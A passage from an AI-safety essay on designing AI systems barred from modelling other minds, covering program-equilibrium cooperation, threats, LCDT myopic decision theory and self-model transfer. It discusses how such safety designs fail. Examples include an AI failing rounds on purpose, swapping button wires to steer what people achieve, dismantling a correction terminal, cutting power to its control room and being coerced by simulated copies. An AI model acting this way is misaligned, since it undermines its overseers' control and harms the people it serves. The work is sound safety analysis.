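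The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus first solved a simplified version. During a match, it recalculated the later parts of each hand in more detail, using a method designed to leave the opponent no better off, whatever cards they held.

Brown and Sandholm explain that a player who tries to exploit an opponent's mistakes becomes exploitable too, so Libratus mostly didn't do this. But each night it checked which opening bets the humans had used most and calculated better responses to some of them. This record of their bets is a behavioural model, which the ban allows, and the improvements worked against any opponent.

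Its successor, Pluribus, played the six-player game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand at tables with five professionals, and 32 when five copies of it played against one professional. Each result comes from 10,000 hands and has a standard error of about half its size, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, and it won with a very crude model of a poker player. When it looked ahead, it allowed each player four ways of continuing: its own basic strategy, or versions of that strategy that fold, call or raise more often.

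Worst-case guarantees are much weaker with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Spacing the players evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it, and players who each work out a different one will end up badly spaced. Pluribus had no guarantee of winning, although it did win.

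Self-play also needs an opponent, for which it uses a copy of the system. This is harmless in poker because the copy is little more than a table of probabilities for each situation. But a system that reasons in depth about its choices would be running its own mind as the opponent, perhaps millions of times, and a ban covering the system's own mind would forbid that.

Diplomacy is harder to play this way. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Researchers at Meta found that a system trained only by self-play learned a style that didn't fit with players who had learned from human games. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, learned from tens of thousands of human games to predict each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It planned its own moves and messages around these predictions. Over 40 games in an online league, it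 scored more than twice the human average.

Cicero is close to what the ban is meant to prevent, because it predicted what people intended and wrote messages to win their support. General-purpose language models have since taken over much of this work, and by 2025 they could play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, without special training. Because these models learn from human writing, the work has moved further from anything a behaviourist AI could use.

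### Where worst-case play fails

Suppose a storm is coming, and the grid AI and the AI of a neighbouring town must each decide whether to share spare power. The payoffs in the table, with the grid AI's listed first, form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Neighbour shares | Neighbour withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid AI shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Grid AI withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Withholding guarantees at least 1, while sharing might bring nothing, so withholding has the better worst case. If both towns withhold, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both shared.

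If the towns face this choice often, a very small behavioural model solves the problem. The grid AI can play tit for tat, which means sharing the first time and then copying whatever the neighbour did last. With these payoffs, the neighbour can't do better than sharing every time, as long as the chance of another round is always at least two thirds. The grid AI has to remember only the neighbour's last action and needs no model of the neighbour's mind.

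A one-off deal has no past moves to copy, but AI systems, unlike people, can show each other their code.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Here, cooperating means sharing and defecting means withholding. At least three kinds of program can achieve cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

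**The identity check** cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If one town submits it, the other does best to submit it too, since any other program gets at most 1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment in the code is enough to cause defection, even though comments don't affect what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

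**FairBot**, which Barasz and colleagues studied as a replacement, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which was the obstacle to approving a successor. Let A mean "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B mean "FairBot 2 cooperates", and write □ for "it is provable that".

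1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it can prove A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if it can prove B. So □A → B, and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
4. Both programs find the proof, if they search for long enough, and cooperate.

A pair of FairBots is stable only if neither side can gain by switching programs, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) checks separately. A town that switches to a defecting program gets 1 instead of 3, because the other side's FairBot then defects too.

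This logic doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, explains that swapping the labels of the two actions would make the programs defect against each other just as reliably. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, compares the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it matters that the programs search for the good prophecy.

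FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 3 when defecting would have got it 5. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

**Simulation**, which seems simpler than proof, means running the other program and copying what it does. If both programs do this, each runs the other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this by having the program cooperate without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy it. When two such programs meet, they form a chain of simulations that ends when one program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that cooperation. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, so 20 if ε is 0.05.

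An unconditional defector does badly against this program. With ε at 0.05, it gets 5 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.20, while a cooperator gets 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each simulation taking the place of the previous round. Kovarik (2024) describes a related arrangement in which agents jointly watch a nested simulation of their situation before they act, and shows that it is strategically equivalent to repeating the game forever.

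The chain becomes a problem with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program of this kind can't run more than one simulation without risking endless recursion. If there were three players and each program simulated the other two, then at ε = 0.05 each program would start 1.9 more simulations on average, and the number running would tend to grow without limit.

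### Which of these programs the ban allows

| Program | What it does with the rival's code | Cooperates with | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Compares it with its own | Exact copies | Allowed |
| FairBot | Searches for a proof of what it will do | Programs that provably cooperate with it | Doubtful |
| Simulation with probability ε | Runs it | Programs that cooperate when simulated | Forbidden, unless the code is known to be harmless |

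The identity check only compares two texts, so it contains no model of the rival. But the builders of both systems have to agree in advance on the exact program.

FairBot tests for behaviour, but it does so by reading the rival's code and working out how the rival reaches its choice. When the rival is also a FairBot, the proof depends on what the rival can prove, so it represents the rival's reasoning. One possible way round this is for the rival to supply the proof and the grid AI only to check it, as with the successor's gate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) divided the work the same way in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Language models wrote most of the paper's 159,000 lines of code for a proof checker, and the researchers trusted a theorem only once the checker had accepted it. Even so, Oesterheld doubts that anyone can prove much about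 the programs people use in practice.

Simulation breaks the ban most clearly, because the grid AI would run its rival and itself about 20 times in total to make one decision. This does no harm if both programs are short scripts, and a test for personhood could rule out that they are persons. Cooper and colleagues see an advantage in simulation working on programs nobody can interpret, but personhood would also be hardest to rule out for those programs.

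Oesterheld uses "behaviourism" to mean that a program's choice should depend on what the other program does, not on how it is written. By that standard, the simulating program is behaviourist and the identity check is not. The ban almost reverses this classification because it restricts which computations happen inside the AI, and running a program is often the best way to find out exactly how it behaves.

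### How much an agent needs to know about its rival

An AI may see all of a rival's code, none of it, or have one of many kinds of partial information about it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that program games lose their advantage if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player observes. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both sides defect. An AI that can learn nothing about its rival's program is in this position.

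They also tested eight programs with partial information about their opponents. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated only if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with was high enough. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 50%, the signal needed to remove 14%.

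These signals were based on how the programs act against various opponents, so they were behavioural models. This suggests that a behaviourist AI could learn enough about a rival to cooperate. But several of the programs used proofs or simulations to decide which opponents to cooperate with. When the programs had full information, every fully cooperative equilibrium required both players to use a bounded version of FairBot at least one time in nine. The set of programs didn't include the identity check, which might have worked in FairBot's place.

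A behaviourist AI could also let its rival do the modelling. If it publishes a program that plainly cooperates, a FairBot can easily prove this and will cooperate in return. But defectors and PrudentBot would exploit this program, so the AI would need other information, such as a rival's record, to decide when the program is safe to use.

### Language models that write the programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how language models behave when they can read each other's programs. Two agents based on Kimi K2, an open model, each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Each experiment repeated this ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive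 where it helped.

The programs read the opponent's code most in the first round of writing. After that, they read it far less and relied on the history of play instead. They also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. So in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that were free to inspect each other's code mostly settled on behavioural models, which a behaviourist AI would have to use anyway.

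This didn't happen in a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid. The programs grew more complex, and one agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which agents would spread if successful agents were imitated. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers would take over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on how common each was at the start.

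Between rounds, the agents kept studying each other's short scripts, not the language models that wrote them. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous program. This suggests that a behaviourist AI and its rivals could deal with each other through short published programs. The ban could allow the AI to read those programs but not to reason about the minds behind them. This would work best if the rivals couldn't replace their programs at will, because predicting how a rival will rewrite its program requires a model of the rival.

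Language models are already fairly good at reading such scripts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

### Threats that never reach their target

Knowing less about a rival can also be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can't influence someone who never receives it. A kidnapper who knows that nobody will read the ransom note has less reason to kidnap anyone. Similarly, a rival has no reason to threaten an AI that never models what the rival would do after a refusal. This argument is part of the case for not modelling distant superintelligences.

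Program games let us test the argument with numbers. Oesterheld points out that they can also sustain unequal bargains. Suppose the neighbouring town submits a program that shares 60% of the time if the grid AI always shares, and never shares otherwise. If the grid AI accepts, it gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and the neighbour gets 3.8. Refusing would bring it only 1, so an AI that understands the offer should accept it, and every rival that knows this has a reason to make the same offer.

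Now suppose the grid AI can't take in such an offer. It submits an identity check and looks no further. If the neighbour learns this before choosing its own program, its best choice is to submit a copy, and both get 3. But if the neighbour has already committed itself, its program carries out the threat automatically, and both get 1. If a proportion q of rivals commit themselves in advance, the grid AI gets on average

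3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q

This beats giving in as long as q is below 60%, but that threshold falls as threats get harsher. If the punishment left the grid AI with −10 instead of 1, ignorance would beat giving in only if fewer than about 9% of rivals carried it out.

Ignorance therefore deters rivals that make threats only when they expect to gain from them, provided they know that their target is ignorant. It doesn't deter a rival that has committed itself in advance to carrying out its threats or that wants to frighten other targets. An AI that understood threats but always refused them would discourage the same rivals, and it could also warn its engineers to protect the equipment. Oesterheld gives "We don't negotiate with terrorists" as an example of a rule that works like a line in a country's source code. It is hard to convince rivals that the AI will keep to the rule when refusing would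 harm its interests.

Threats can still work on an AI under the ban. Suppose a rival repeatedly demands £1,000 from a grid AI. The AI refuses ten times, and after three of those refusals a power line fails, costing £10,000 each time. The AI's records now put the average cost of refusing at £3,000, so it pays the next demand. By carrying out its threats, the rival has in effect trained the AI to pay, even though the AI has no idea that anyone is threatening it.

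Builders could tell the AI to leave losses from a rival's threats out of its calculations, but the AI would first have to recognise them. Power lines also fail in storms, and a supplier that raises its prices after a refusal may only be bargaining. A loss results from a threat only if the rival caused it in order to change the AI's behaviour, which is a fact about the rival's aims.

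## Planning as if one's actions could not influence any agent

A behaviourist AI has trouble recognising a threat because it can't represent what its rival wants. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a rule that instead restricts how an AI uses its knowledge of other minds when it acts. The AI can model people and other AIs in any detail, but it plans as if nothing it does could change what any of them decides.

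Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception, but nobody can define it precisely enough to forbid, so they looked for a broader property that rules out deception along with some harmless behaviour. An AI that sees no way to change anyone's decisions has no reason to deceive them.

They call this property myopia, which usually means short-sightedness about time. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a trained kind of myopia, in which developers optimise each action against a human's judgement of whether it is good. LCDT is short-sighted about agents rather than time, so it permits plans that take decades as long as they don't work by changing an agent's decision.

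### How the cut works

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action whose effects have the highest expected value. LCDT, short for "lonely" causal decision theory, alters the agent's picture of those effects just before it chooses:

1. The AI builds the most accurate causal diagram it can, with arrows from causes to effects.
2. It tags every point in the diagram where an agent makes a decision, including its own later decisions.
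3. It finds every path from its present action to a tagged decision and deletes the last arrow on the path, the one that enters the decision.
4. It fills the gap using a fixed prior, which is a set of probabilities for its own present action. It averages the other agent's responses over this prior.
5. It finds the best action in the altered diagram and carries it out in the real world.

If π(a) is the prior for action a, and P(h | a) is the real chance that a person makes decision h after a, the altered diagram gives h the probability

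P_cut(h) = Σ_a π(a) P(h | a)

whichever action the AI takes.

Suppose an engineer approves maintenance plan A with probability 0.9 and plan B with probability 0.1, and the grid AI scores 1 for approval. An ordinary planner proposes A. With an even prior over the two plans, an LCDT system expects (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5 from proposing either one, so it is indifferent. A prior of 0.8 for A would raise both expected scores to 0.74, and the system would still be indifferent. The AI therefore has no reason to trick the engineer into approving a bad plan, but also none to propose a good one.

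Shimi and Hubinger checked the theory against a set of small problems. Some of them involve HCH, an idealised adviser made of a person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same.

| Problem | Ordinary causal planner | LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Match a person who picks option b three times in four | Picks b | Picks b |
| The same, with a chance to rewrite itself first | Sees no gain in rewriting itself | Expects rewriting itself to change nothing |
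| Match a person over many rounds, where early failures make the last round easy | Fails on purpose | Matches whenever it can |
| Win approval from a person | Picks the approved action | Indifferent |
| Win approval that a program calculates | Picks the approved action | Picks the approved action |
| Imitate HCH, with a chance to alter its own model of HCH | Makes the model easier to predict | Leaves the model alone |

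In the game with many rounds, the person copies the AI in the last round if the AI has failed every earlier round, and otherwise chooses at random. Suppose there are three early rounds worth 1 point each and a last round worth 10. Matching the person in the early rounds earns 3 points plus an average of 5 in the last round, for a total of 8, while failing them all on purpose earns 10. An LCDT system takes the early points because it doesn't expect its failures to affect the person's last choice.

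Planning this way greatly limits what an AI can do. Shimi and Hubinger admit that such an AI can't even ask someone to open a door. Koen Holtman, who designs related safety mechanisms, pointed out in the comments that if a person supplies the AI's reward, the AI will rate all behaviours as equally good. If a sensor supplies the reward, the AI may work very well, and it will have less incentive to manipulate bystanders.

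Under LCDT, the grid AI would never pay a rival to stop damaging power lines, because it would expect the same damage whether it paid or not. But it would withhold power in every storm, even from a neighbour that plays tit for tat. With that neighbour, it would get 5 in the first storm and 1 in each later one, whereas sharing would have brought 3 every time.

### Finding the agents

Now suppose the AI's diagram describes the engineer as light entering an eye, signals passing between neurons and a finger pressing a button. The diagram contains no agent, so the AI has nothing to tag and no arrow to cut. Plan A again scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1, so the AI can gain from any trick that makes B look like A. Shimi and Hubinger accept that all of LCDT's guarantees disappear if the tags are wrong. An AI that can gain by influencing people does better with a diagram that has no people in it, so using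 such a diagram is a natural candidate for the nearest unblocked strategy.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that could supply the tags. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7. If the mouse learns that an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, it starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not move if the pipe became wider.

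In the test, an experimenter changes how each part of the system works and records which other parts adapt. A part counts as a decision if it adapts because of its effects and stops adapting once the experimenter disconnects those effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that the test correctly identifies the decisions under certain assumptions, including that every agent always responds in the best possible way.

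People pass the test easily. A thermostat fails because it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. A trained AI whose parameters no longer change also fails, although Kenton and colleagues would count the AI together with its training process as an agent. If the grid AI's tags applied the test to the trained AI alone, the grid AI could treat a successor whose training had finished as an ordinary machine and plan to influence everything the successor does.

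The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the test labels those effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues warn that the diagram's level of detail can determine whether the test finds any agents, so the test doesn't settle how to treat an engineer described as a collection of neurons.

Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the AI to tag agents the way people do, because people tend to see agents everywhere. Tagging too many things as agents is a bigger problem under LCDT than under the ban, because an AI that tagged a thermostat as an agent would believe it couldn't make the thermostat turn on the heating.

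### Plans with more than one step

Because LCDT also cuts the arrows to the AI's own later decisions, it seems to rule out any plan with more than one step. Suppose the AI can pay 1 for a key that its later self could use to gain 10. An ordinary planner expects its later self to use the key, so buying it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. An LCDT system can't treat using the key as a consequence of buying it, and takes the chance of use from its prior:

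- If that chance is 0.2, the key is worth (0.2 × 10) − 1 = 1, so the AI buys it.
- If it is 0.05, the key is worth (0.05 × 10) − 1 = −0.5, so the AI doesn't.

The objection is therefore too strong. Buying the key can pay off by changing what the later decision achieves, even if the decision itself stays the same. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an AI that starts a paperclip factory because it already expects its later self to keep working on it.

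But long plans quickly become unattractive. If a plan needs five later steps, and the prior gives each an independent chance of 0.8, the AI expects it to succeed about a third of the time. At 0.2 per step, it expects success about once in 3,000 tries. An AI that can choose among thousands of actions at each step will have a low prior for most of them.

A lot therefore depends on the prior. In the comments, Byrnes compared two priors. If the AI expects to do nothing after its present action, it won't start any plan that needs a second step. It also won't gather information or think a problem through in stages, which Byrnes expects any capable system to need. If it expects to go on deciding much as it does now, it can do all this, but it can also make long-term plans again. Shimi agreed with this analysis but had no answer for where the prior should come from, and nobody else has given one.

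An earlier proposal, Jessica Taylor's *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), avoids choosing a prior. It formalises an idea of Chris Olah's in which the AI ignores its influence through one chosen channel. The probabilities for that channel must match what the AI's behaviour would actually produce. In the key example, two outcomes meet this condition. Either the AI expects to use the key, so it buys and uses it, or it expects not to use the key and never buys it.

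In a stranger example from the same discussion, an AI has ten steps to make paperclips, and people press a shutdown button if it has made eight by the eighth step. It scores a point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and a point for each step it spends shut down if somebody does. A commenter calculated that an AI planning in Taylor's way would shut down immediately with probability 4/9, and otherwise make paperclips until the button stopped it. The AI values this policy at about 5.6 points, but it actually scores about 1.1 on average. It could have scored 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping.

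The grid AI could sometimes avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once. If it loads next week's schedule onto a simple timer, no later decision comes between its choice and the result. This works for routine jobs, but the plan can't adjust to a storm.

### What stays connected after the cut

Holtman described LCDT using causal influence diagrams, which mark an agent's decisions, the things it values and everything else with different shapes. In these diagrams, an agent has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to something it values. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses this fact to design AIs that plan in an altered "planning world" and then carry out the chosen action in the real one. LCDT fits this pattern because it cuts the arrows into other agents' decisions, which breaks every path through them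 and makes the AI indifferent to what they decide.

The indifference covers only the decisions. One of Holtman's designs has an input terminal through which people can correct the AI's goals. The AI has no interest in controlling the signal from the terminal, but it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Similarly, an LCDT grid AI might cut off the power to its own control room to save a little money, because in its altered diagram the power cut doesn't change the engineers' decisions.

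Joe Collman, another commenter, found a way for the AI to control what people achieve without influencing their choices. If someone is about to press one of two buttons, the AI can swap the buttons' wires. The AI would have no reason to hide this, so people could often catch it in training. But Collman warned that correcting every case they notice will leave them with the cases they don't notice. Shimi replied that LCDT is only meant to make an AI reveal bad incentives in training, and that correcting them is a separate problem, which Shimi didn't know how to solve.

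An AI using LCDT can also exploit any behaviour that it can predict but not influence. Holtman's example is a robot footballer facing a goalkeeper who has to dive before seeing the shot. The robot's kick can't affect the dive, so there is no arrow to cut, and the robot can use its best model of the goalkeeper.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tests a related method. Designers mark parts of the world as "delicate" instead of tagging agents, and the AI ignores any benefit it would get by changing those parts. In one test, an AI can reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The modified AI takes the long path, though it will use the short one if the person falls in by accident.

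The other test simulated a system that recommends articles and marked the users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in those preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. It removed the incentive to influence users, but their preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences a little.

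### Is the altered picture coherent?

Collman's main objection is that an LCDT system has to plan with contradictory beliefs. Suppose a person flying a kite is equally likely to move it left, move it right or gesture angrily, and the AI considers burning the kite. Because the AI plans as if its actions could not influence the person, it still expects a two-in-three chance that the person will move the kite, even though there will be no kite. Almost any action changes what someone else can do, so Collman argued that the AI must either believe that its actions have no effect at all or hold contradictory beliefs.

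Holtman replied that the altered diagram is weird but still computable. It might show the person holding a loose string and miming the movements. It will always produce a score for each action, though the score may not mean anything. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because it appears only when the AI chooses an action and doesn't affect how it learns about the world. The AI can know that the missing arrows exist while ignoring them when it chooses what to do.

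Collman accepted that the diagrams are internally coherent but still worried that bad inputs would lead to bad decisions. The most damaging example is an AI that considers deleting itself to free up memory. If its diagram has an arrow straight from deletion to free memory, deletion looks useful, because the AI expects its later self to do the same work anyway. If the arrow goes through the later self's use of memory, and the diagram treats that use as part of the later self's decisions, deletion looks pointless. Both diagrams describe the same facts, so the AI's choice depends on how someone drew them. Hubinger replied that an LCDT system would delete itself in training too, where people could see the problem and correct it. This reply covers only mistakes that people can recover from the first time they happen.

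### Using such a system as a simulator

Shimi and Hubinger would use an LCDT system to simulate other systems, above all HCH, rather than to run a grid. People would then rely on its answers. To imitate HCH, the AI only has to match its output to what HCH would output, which requires no influence over anyone. If HCH is honest, the simulator has no reason to add deception of its own.

A simulator could also work on questions about the distant future. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from an AI that cares only about results people can check soon. The AI predicts what it will predict at the next step, and that later prediction determines its reward. Only the last forecast is compared with what happened. An LCDT system should suit this scheme, since it would treat its later forecasts as fixed and have no reason to influence them.

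Collman doubted that LCDT could simulate HCH efficiently. HCH consists of people thinking, so an accurate simulation will probably contain parts that count as agents. The AI would assume it couldn't influence those parts, so it would misjudge any adjustment to its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. The AI would try to simulate agents without creating any, which would be safer if it works but might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman added that a simulation that behaves exactly like an agent seems to be one.

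### Which of the ban's aims it serves

LCDT fully addresses only one of the ban's five aims, preventing the manipulation of programmers, and only if the tags are right. It also makes self-improvement less attractive, because the AI doesn't expect rewriting itself to change its later decisions. But the AI can still study how minds work, and it could build a frozen successor that isn't tagged as an agent.

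LCDT does very little to prevent mindcrime. The AI can run detailed models of people whenever they improve its predictions, and Shimi and Hubinger favour using LCDT to simulate a person many times. Hubinger hoped the AI would avoid creating agents in its simulations, which would help, but Collman pointed out that it could still create some by accident.

The system can also model distant superintelligences, and the cut doesn't protect it from them. A commenter imagined a hostile agent that simulates 1,000 copies of the system and rewards each copy for taking a certain action. If the system thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, it sees only a 1 in 1,001 chance that it is the original, so it has a strong reason to do what the hostile agent wants. The reward can come from a simple program that checks which action the copy took. LCDT doesn't cut the arrow to that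 program, because the program isn't an agent.

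## Whether an exemption for self-models brings back models of others

A strict ban stops a behaviourist AI from finding faults in its own reasoning and from checking how a successor thinks. Builders could fix both problems by exempting the system's own mind, as Yudkowsky's fictional rule does by covering only "other" minds. But an AI allowed to study only itself might still model its programmers, starting by imagining how it would react in their place. People often start this way when they wonder how a friend will take bad news.

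### The transfer argument

The worry has three premises:

1. A good self-model predicts what the system would do in any situation that someone describes.
2. If the description is of another agent's situation, the prediction also holds for that agent, as far as the two are alike.
3. Systems trained on human text are in many ways like people, and copies of one model are almost entirely alike.

If all three are true, an exemption for self-models also gives an AI models of people and of sibling AIs, which are other systems built from the same model.

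Suppose the grid AI uses its self-model to predict whether the engineer on duty will approve a repair. The prediction can be wrong about the engineer only if the self-model is wrong about the grid AI, or if the grid AI and the engineer would choose differently. Let e be how often the self-model is wrong and d how often the two would differ, both measured over the same situations. Then

error about the engineer ≤ e + d

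If the self-model is 90% accurate and the system and the engineer make the same choice 85% of the time, the error is at most 10% + 15% = 25%, so at least 75% of the predictions about the engineer are right. The self-model's errors and these disagreements can also cancel out, which would raise the accuracy to as much as 95%. If there are two options and the errors are independent of the disagreements, the accuracy is (0.9 × 0.85) + (0.1 × 0.15) = 78%. For a copy that always chooses as the system would, d is zero, so the self-model predicts the copy as well as it predicts the system.

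The guaranteed accuracy drops quickly as the self-model's accuracy and the rate of agreement fall. If a self-model is 70% accurate and is applied to someone who agrees with the system 60% of the time, its predictions are only guaranteed to be right 30% of the time. Even 75% may be worse than a simple table. If the engineer approves 80% of all repairs, always predicting approval is right 80% of the time. The exemption therefore matters most in situations that nobody has recorded, where behavioural models are weakest.

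The argument also assumes that the AI knows the engineer's situation. A self-model can't reveal what the engineer has read or wants, so the AI has to learn this some other way.

### How people read minds

Some philosophers think people predict each other in roughly the way premise 2 describes. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes it as using one's own mind to simulate what leads others to act, typically by making decisions in a "pretend" context. To predict whether a colleague will take a job abroad, you pretend to have her salary and family and see what you decide. The rival view is that people apply an unspoken theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Stich and Nichols, who are critics of simulation theory, examine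 the dispute in *Folk Psychology*.

Metapsychology's review of Goldman's book *Simulating Minds* compares the two views to two ways of testing a bridge. Engineers can calculate from the laws of physics whether the bridge will stand, or they can put a scale model in a wind tunnel. The wind tunnel test requires much less theory, but it is informative only if the model resembles the bridge.

Part of the evidence comes from children. A child watches a character put a toy in a box and leave the room, and then someone moves the toy to a basket. Asked where the character will look, younger children often choose the basket. On simulation theory, they put themselves in the character's place but fail to set aside their own knowledge that the toy has moved. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Gordon supported the theory with findings about false beliefs, and the psychologist Paul Harris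 added more evidence. Alison Gopnik and Josef Perner argued against it, though Perner later defended a mixture of the two views.

Goldman argues that people must be able to attribute mental states to themselves before they can attribute them to others by simulation, but Gordon denies this. If machines work as Goldman describes, a ban on self-models would also block simulation, and exempting self-models would make it possible again. If Gordon is right, simulation requires only the ability to make decisions, which a behaviourist AI has with or without the exemption. The ban already covers running something like another agent's reasoning, but this would be hard to detect in an AI that routinely uses the same procedure to make its own decisions.

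In *How we know our own minds*, Peter Carruthers (2009) argues that people know their own beliefs and decisions by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other minds. The process is so fast that it feels like direct access. Part of the evidence is confabulation, in which people sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. In one well-known case, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain, which surgeons had disconnected from the half that controls speech. The patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

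If an AI understands itself and others through the same ability, builders can't allow one and prevent the other. The best evidence against a single shared ability would be people who can understand their own minds but not other people's, or the reverse. According to the abstract reproduced in *How we know our own minds* (Bownds, 2008), Carruthers considers claims that people with schizophrenia can read other minds but not their own, and that autistic people show the opposite pattern. He accepts neither claim. The exemption would require something like the pattern claimed for autistic people, self-knowledge without knowledge of others. The evidence from people therefore offers builders little reassurance, although engineers can give a machine a structure that no brain has.

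### Agents that use themselves as the model

An early experiment designed agents around premise 2. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to play games in which each player has a hidden goal. The network takes in the state of the game, the player's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a move. To improve its guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guessed goal until the network outputs the move the other player just made.

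A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose that in certain positions an agent that wanted orange coins would step left with probability 0.9, and one that wanted blue coins with probability 0.3. If the other player steps left twice in such positions, the odds in favour of orange are (0.9 × 0.9) to (0.3 × 0.3), or nine to one.

In one game, two players share a reward: the square of the number of coins collected in the first player's colour, plus the square for the second player's colour, minus the square for a third, useless colour. Collecting four coins in each player's colour and no useless ones scores 32 points, while replacing two of one player's coins with useless ones scores only 16, so it helps to know the partner's colour. Some agents used a behavioural model, learning to predict the partner's next move. Their predictions were right about half the time, but they still collected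 as many useless coins as coins in their partner's colour. Agents that used themselves as the model collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour.

The gap was wider in a competitive game where players needed the same scarce ingredients. Agents that used themselves to model their opponents won about 75–80% of games, while opponents with a behavioural model or no model of the other player won 15–20%. Across the three games Raileanu and colleagues tried, agents correctly inferred the other player's goal in about 60–80% of episodes.

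In the third game, one player had to hold a door open while the other walked through it. Agents could use themselves as a model only after learning both roles, and their advantage was smaller. Raileanu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes "the other player is just like the self", which was nearly true of these agents because they had all trained in the same small worlds.

These agents had no separate self-model. They predicted others with the same network that chose their own moves, and the method added no parameters to it. Inspectors looking in such a system for a part that models others would find nothing to remove. This fits Gordon's version of simulation theory, and it means refusing the exemption would not prevent the transfer.

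Some researchers want AI systems to use self-models to model others. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a robot with a "Consequence Engine" that models the results of its own actions in order to predict another agent's. The paper also describes a language model's understanding of itself as a first step towards simulating other minds.

### Whether language models keep the two apart

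A language model might store what it believes and what others believe in separate places, which could let developers remove one and keep the other. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for these places in a seven-billion-parameter model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk while Noor is busy. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They then tried to predict from this activity whether a statement about the milk was true, and whether Noor would think it was true.

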